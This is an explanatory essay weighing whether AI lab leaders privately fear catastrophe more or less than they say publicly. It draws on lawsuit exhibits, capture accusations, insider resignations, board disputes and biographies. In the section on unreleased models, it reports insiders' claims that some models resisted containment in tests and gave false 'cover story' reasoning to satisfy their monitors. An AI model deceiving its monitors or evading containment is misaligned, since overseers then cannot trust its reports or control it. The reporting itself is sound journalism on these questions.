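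The published passages of the journal contain no such surprise about risk. The subject comes up in notes of a September 2017 call, when Sutskever suggested that a new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk [existential risk] by building friendly AGI". He raised it as wording for a company structure, and the conversation soon moved on to the company's name. Brockman's notes from November include a sceptical question about Musk, similar to one outsiders now ask about the lab leaders: if he really thought AGI would come first and change everything, why wouldn't he risk his own money?

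### Few words about risk

Most of the published material is about control, money and rivalry. The Tech Emails Files lists 11 documents from the case under Altman's name, and nearly all the titles concern funding, Musk or competitors. The founders do use probabilities, but about technical progress and OpenAI's prospects. Musk put DeepMind's chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years at more than 10 percent, and OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without drastic changes at 0 percent. OpenAI's two collections contain no estimate by Altman or Brockman of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, and nothing signed by Amodei.

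The trial didn't fill this gap. Musk testified that "the biggest risk is that AI kills us all", and the next morning the judge told the lawyers, "Issues of extinction are excluded", as The Information reported. Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, testified about unemployment, disinformation and a race that each company feels it has to join, according to Local News Matters. He had no opportunity to say under oath what chief executives had told him.

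The lack of such statements in the court exhibits is still weak evidence against a large hidden fear. If Musk's lawyers had found an email in which Altman privately put the risk at 50 percent while courting investors, they would have had every reason to use it, since it would have made him look reckless. But they were suing over a charity, and they published only a fraction of the material they had.

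### The opposite charge

Some prominent people in the industry think AI leaders sound more frightened in public than they really are. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, said in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. The same month Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

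Regulatory capture is the bending of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Large AI companies could benefit from costly rules that hurt smaller rivals more. If licences and audits cost every developer $5 million a year, to take an invented figure, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Fear also works as advertising, since a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Fortune (2023) described a third motive alleged by some critics, which is to use talk of extinction to distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias.

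The advertising point has some merit. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and critics called this a publicity stunt. The next month it announced its for-profit arm, and by November it had released the full model. Brockman's email of January 2018 is more direct evidence of what moved investors. He reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite for investments". But his pitch was that AGI might be close, and he doesn't say that the danger attracted anyone.

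Anthropic's S-1 is evidence against the idea that AI leaders voice fear mainly to attract investors. The company softened its warnings of catastrophe in that filing, which it would be unlikely to do if they helped to sell shares.

OpenAI's lobbying gives evidence both for and against the capture theory, which holds that leaders exaggerate the danger to win rules that hold back rivals. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models and for mandatory independent audits, which is roughly what the theory predicts. That month he, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that developers of less capable models should be free of such burdens, which would spare most startups but not a rival that was catching up. But OpenAI's efforts against mandatory audits, which Bores complained about in 2026, are evidence against the theory, because the company should have welcomed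 audits if they mainly hurt smaller rivals.

Those efforts, which reached several states, therefore weaken the claim that OpenAI wants rules in order to shut out competitors. They strengthen a different suspicion, that Altman's warnings commit the company to nothing and it resists once a rule would burden it. A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI wants a single national system rather than a patchwork of state laws. A leader may also be more worried than the staff and investors who decide what the company lobbies for. We can't infer his risk estimate from this, but it is a good reason to give his general support for regulation less weight than his company's position on a particular bill.

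The private papers are the best evidence against the charge that leaders invented the fear. Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever were writing about safety in 2015 and 2016, when OpenAI had no product to advertise and there was no serious prospect of regulation that the labs could turn to their advantage. Musk was a party to almost all of these exchanges, so some of the worry may have been meant to flatter him. But flattery is a poor explanation for Hassabis's email, in which he told Musk that Musk's new project might be dangerous.

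If fear were good marketing, more companies would use it. Mark Zuckerberg called the fears far-fetched in 2016, and Huang has built Nvidia into one of the most valuable companies in the world while dismissing them. Both men also have business reasons to dismiss the fears. A slowdown in AI would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and strict rules might have banned the AI models that Meta gave away for years. Fear may also be more useful to a lab that recruits worried researchers than to a chipmaker, so the comparison isn't decisive.

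Amodei's warnings have hurt him politically, most visibly in Sacks's attack. Anthropic also lists its conflict with the Pentagon among the risks in its S-1, but that conflict began over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so it's a poor measure of the political harm from talking about extinction. Amodei angrily called Huang's version of his views an outrageous lie. His anger proves little, but by 2025 a cynic seeking favours from Washington could have chosen a more popular message.

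The charge of exaggeration, like the charge of concealment, needs proof from private messages. It would take one that called the danger small, written at about the time its author was publicly calling it large. The published papers contain no such message from Altman, Hassabis or Brockman, though they do show leaders using a seemingly sincere fear to their own advantage. Brockman wrote his line about everyone dying under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". He saw that caring about safety would help the company win over governments and researchers, which is compatible with his being afraid.

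## What staff, former board members and authors report from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and explained why on X. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that "I hear the same people express fear privately" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

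Coxon says he heard these people himself, but he doesn't name them or quote any conversation. He groups executives with senior researchers, so the remark might not be about any chief executive. He also doesn't quantify their fear.

His access was limited. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, which may not have involved much time with the chief executive. He is also very worried about AI himself, and may hear fear in remarks that another listener would find cautious. According to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), he told the BBC that failing to slow AI soon carries "a strong chance" of ending humanity.

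On the other hand, Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in raising the company's value, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. In the same interview he said that serious industry leaders are "on record" about the potential for human extinction. So by his account, leaders play down their fear in the press but don't hide the danger altogether.

### The colleagues who backed him

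Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

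Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a thread posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible ones.

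Others joined in, including some from the other two companies, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more hesitant, saying he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace terrifying. Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

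These are named people, most of them speaking about their current employer, and their statements make it very hard to believe that the fear inside the labs is a marketing stunt. The statements are much weaker evidence that leaders conceal that fear. Hubinger was replying to the post about softened phrasing, but he confirmed the fear, not the softening. His estimate is also no higher than the 25 percent that Amodei, his chief executive, had given in public, though the two estimates don't cover quite the same outcomes.

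Marks's remark about seniority is more informative because it concerns the leaders themselves. If it is right, they are more worried than most of their staff. That fits what Amodei says publicly. It would reveal more about Altman and Hassabis, who give no figures, but Marks works for neither of them.

Amodei didn't dispute Coxon's account. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In an interview that month he went further, saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This is a remarkable statement from a sitting chief executive, but it accuses an industry rather than a person, and Amodei benefits from looking franker than his rivals.

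One account describes how Amodei talks to investors in private. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates a long report by The Information about a meeting early that year. A director suggested improving Anthropic's image with a campaign about benefits such as drug discovery. People who were there recalled that Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this time the matter was existential. His words have been translated into Chinese and back, so the exact wording is unreliable, but the meaning is clear. He sounded much as he does in public, even though this audience would have liked to hear something soothing.

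According to the same report, before OpenAI trained GPT-3, Amodei's safety team worried that the model might reach AGI level, and this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. The worry was mistaken, but it was probably sincere, given that it held up such a large investment.

### Executives who seem out of touch

Eleven weeks after Marks's thread, other insiders gave a different picture of their bosses in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some gave false "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to stop training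 new models entirely.

Several employees also told Mills that executives "have become out of touch with the severity of safety risks", and researchers feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If these employees are right, the leaders privately underestimate the risks, which is almost the reverse of the usual accusation that they are more worried than they admit.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model. Both replies are about policy, so they don't show how worried the executives are.

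Mills's sources and Marks contradict each other only if they mean the same people and the same kind of worry, and they may not. "Senior" employees include veteran researchers as well as executives. In July 2026 more than 1,100 lab employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. That supports Marks, but a chief scientist works more closely with the experiments than most executives do.

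The companies may also differ. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them. Mills doesn't say which companies employ the people who complained about executives.

A third possibility seems the most likely, which is that executives worry about catastrophe but know less than their staff about how particular models behave. An executive can put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and still not know how badly last week's model behaved in testing. Staff also have to judge their bosses largely by their decisions, and an executive who presses ahead because he thinks a rival would otherwise win looks to them just like one who isn't worried.

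### Belief and conduct at OpenAI

The better-known accounts by former OpenAI insiders have the same problem. Most of them describe a leader who says safety matters and then doesn't act accordingly. That is a serious charge, but it isn't evidence that he privately thinks AI is more dangerous than he says. If anything, such conduct suggests he is less worried than he says, as does OpenAI's lobbying against audits.

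OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and Tasha McCauley, who also voted to remove him, argued in *The Economist* that month that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

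Both women testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Toner said the board often learned of big developments from Twitter and not from Altman, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go before the safety board that reviews models before release. If he did, he was careless or impatient about a particular check. That tells us little about his view of superintelligence, since someone terrified of a future system might think GPT-4 Turbo harmless.

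Ilya Sutskever, who also voted to remove Altman, gave a deposition in the same case in October 2025. He confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Much of his material came from Murati, and he conceded under questioning that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. His main complaint in the memo was that Altman was dishonest with colleagues, not that he hid how dangerous he thought AI was. OpenAI's answer to the former directors was a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about product safety or the pace of development.

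The clearest gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct involves the team that Jan Leike and Sutskever led, which worked on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team never received that share. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

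Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that in 2023 he had privately urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend less effort on making the models more capable. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. OpenAI told Roose that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it reveals no hidden view. Altman was publicly calling for more safety work in 2023, so he agreed in private with what he was saying in public. He may have meant it and given way to other pressures, or he may have been being polite to a worried employee. Kokotajlo's own risk estimate was 70 percent, and he would surely have mentioned it if Altman had given a similar estimate.

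Until May 2024, former OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and OpenAI dropped it. The silence of people who left before then is therefore very weak evidence about what Altman privately believes, but silence since then is stronger evidence. In more than two years, no former employee has published a private statement in which he rated the danger far higher than he does in public.

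David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, said in The Jerusalem Post's article that the companies are "overplaying" how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. If he is right, leaders who say publicly that they can't slow down alone are exaggerating their helplessness, and would be less resigned in private than they sound.

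### Bunkers

Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker" at a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023. One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever answered, and added that going into it would of course be optional.

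Sutskever very probably said it, since Hao's source was a researcher who was there and two other people told her that he often mentioned such a bunker. It is less clear whether he was serious. The line about it being optional sounds like a joke, though people do make running jokes about things that worry them. In Hao's account, the bunker was to protect the scientists once governments everywhere wanted the technology, which is a fear of spies and war. A concrete shelter would make little sense as a defence against a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead.

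Altman has described his disaster preparations in public. In 2016 he told Tad Friend of *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. The disasters he had in mind were a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and nuclear war over scarce resources. Most of the supplies suit a virus or a nuclear war. In 2023 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that "no gas mask is helping anyone" if AI went as badly as it could.

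Tristan Harris also brought up bunkers in 2026. But a shelter is weak evidence of what its owner thinks about AI, because so many rich people have one. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, guessed in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of refuge. If everyone who fears AI owned a shelter and half of those who don't fear it did too, learning that someone owns one would only double the odds that they fear AI.

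### Hassabis and his biographer

Insiders have said much less about Hassabis. The best-documented private worry is about who controls powerful AI. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more independence, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google turned them down. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), also covers the negotiations.

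The gap between public and private was real while the negotiations lasted, because the public saw a contented Google subsidiary while its founders were trying to loosen Google's hold on their work. Their years of bargaining suggest that they believed in the danger, since few people would press their employer for that long over something they didn't believe. But the danger was that the wrong people would control AGI, and a founder who wanted more power for himself might have asked for the same thing.

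Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, which gives the book authority. But it is a poor source for views Hassabis keeps private, because he knew that whatever he told a biographer would end up in print. The worried scientist in the biography is consistent with the "cautious optimist" who calls the risk "non-zero", and neither portrait includes a numerical estimate of that risk.

### What a few hundred people expected

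OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner from its superintelligence safety team in April 2024. He says it was for sharing a document with outside researchers, but OpenAI disputed his account. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays about a belief he shared with a wider circle. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that AI could then automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of the decade.

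Aschenbrenner's essays are mostly about AI timelines and rivalry with China, though they are often cited as proof that insiders knew something terrible. He warned that things could go badly wrong during a very fast takeoff, but he thought controlling superintelligence was a solvable problem, and he was impatient with people who considered doom likely.

His dates have been fairly accurate so far. He predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and by November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. His larger forecasts remain open, since 2027 hasn't arrived and Mills reports that even the internal models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field. His confidence about safety looks less justified, given what Hubinger says about the lack of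 a plan.

If the circle did expect AGI this soon in 2024, most newspaper readers didn't know. But its leaders soon made the dates public. When Aschenbrenner published, superintelligence by the end of 2030 meant within about 2,400 days, and three months later Altman wrote publicly of "a few thousand days".

Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund named after the essays, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. He therefore profits when other people come to share his view of AI's progress, but the fund is also good evidence that he holds that view himself. It isn't evidence of his views on extinction, because a bet on AI companies pays out only if people survive.
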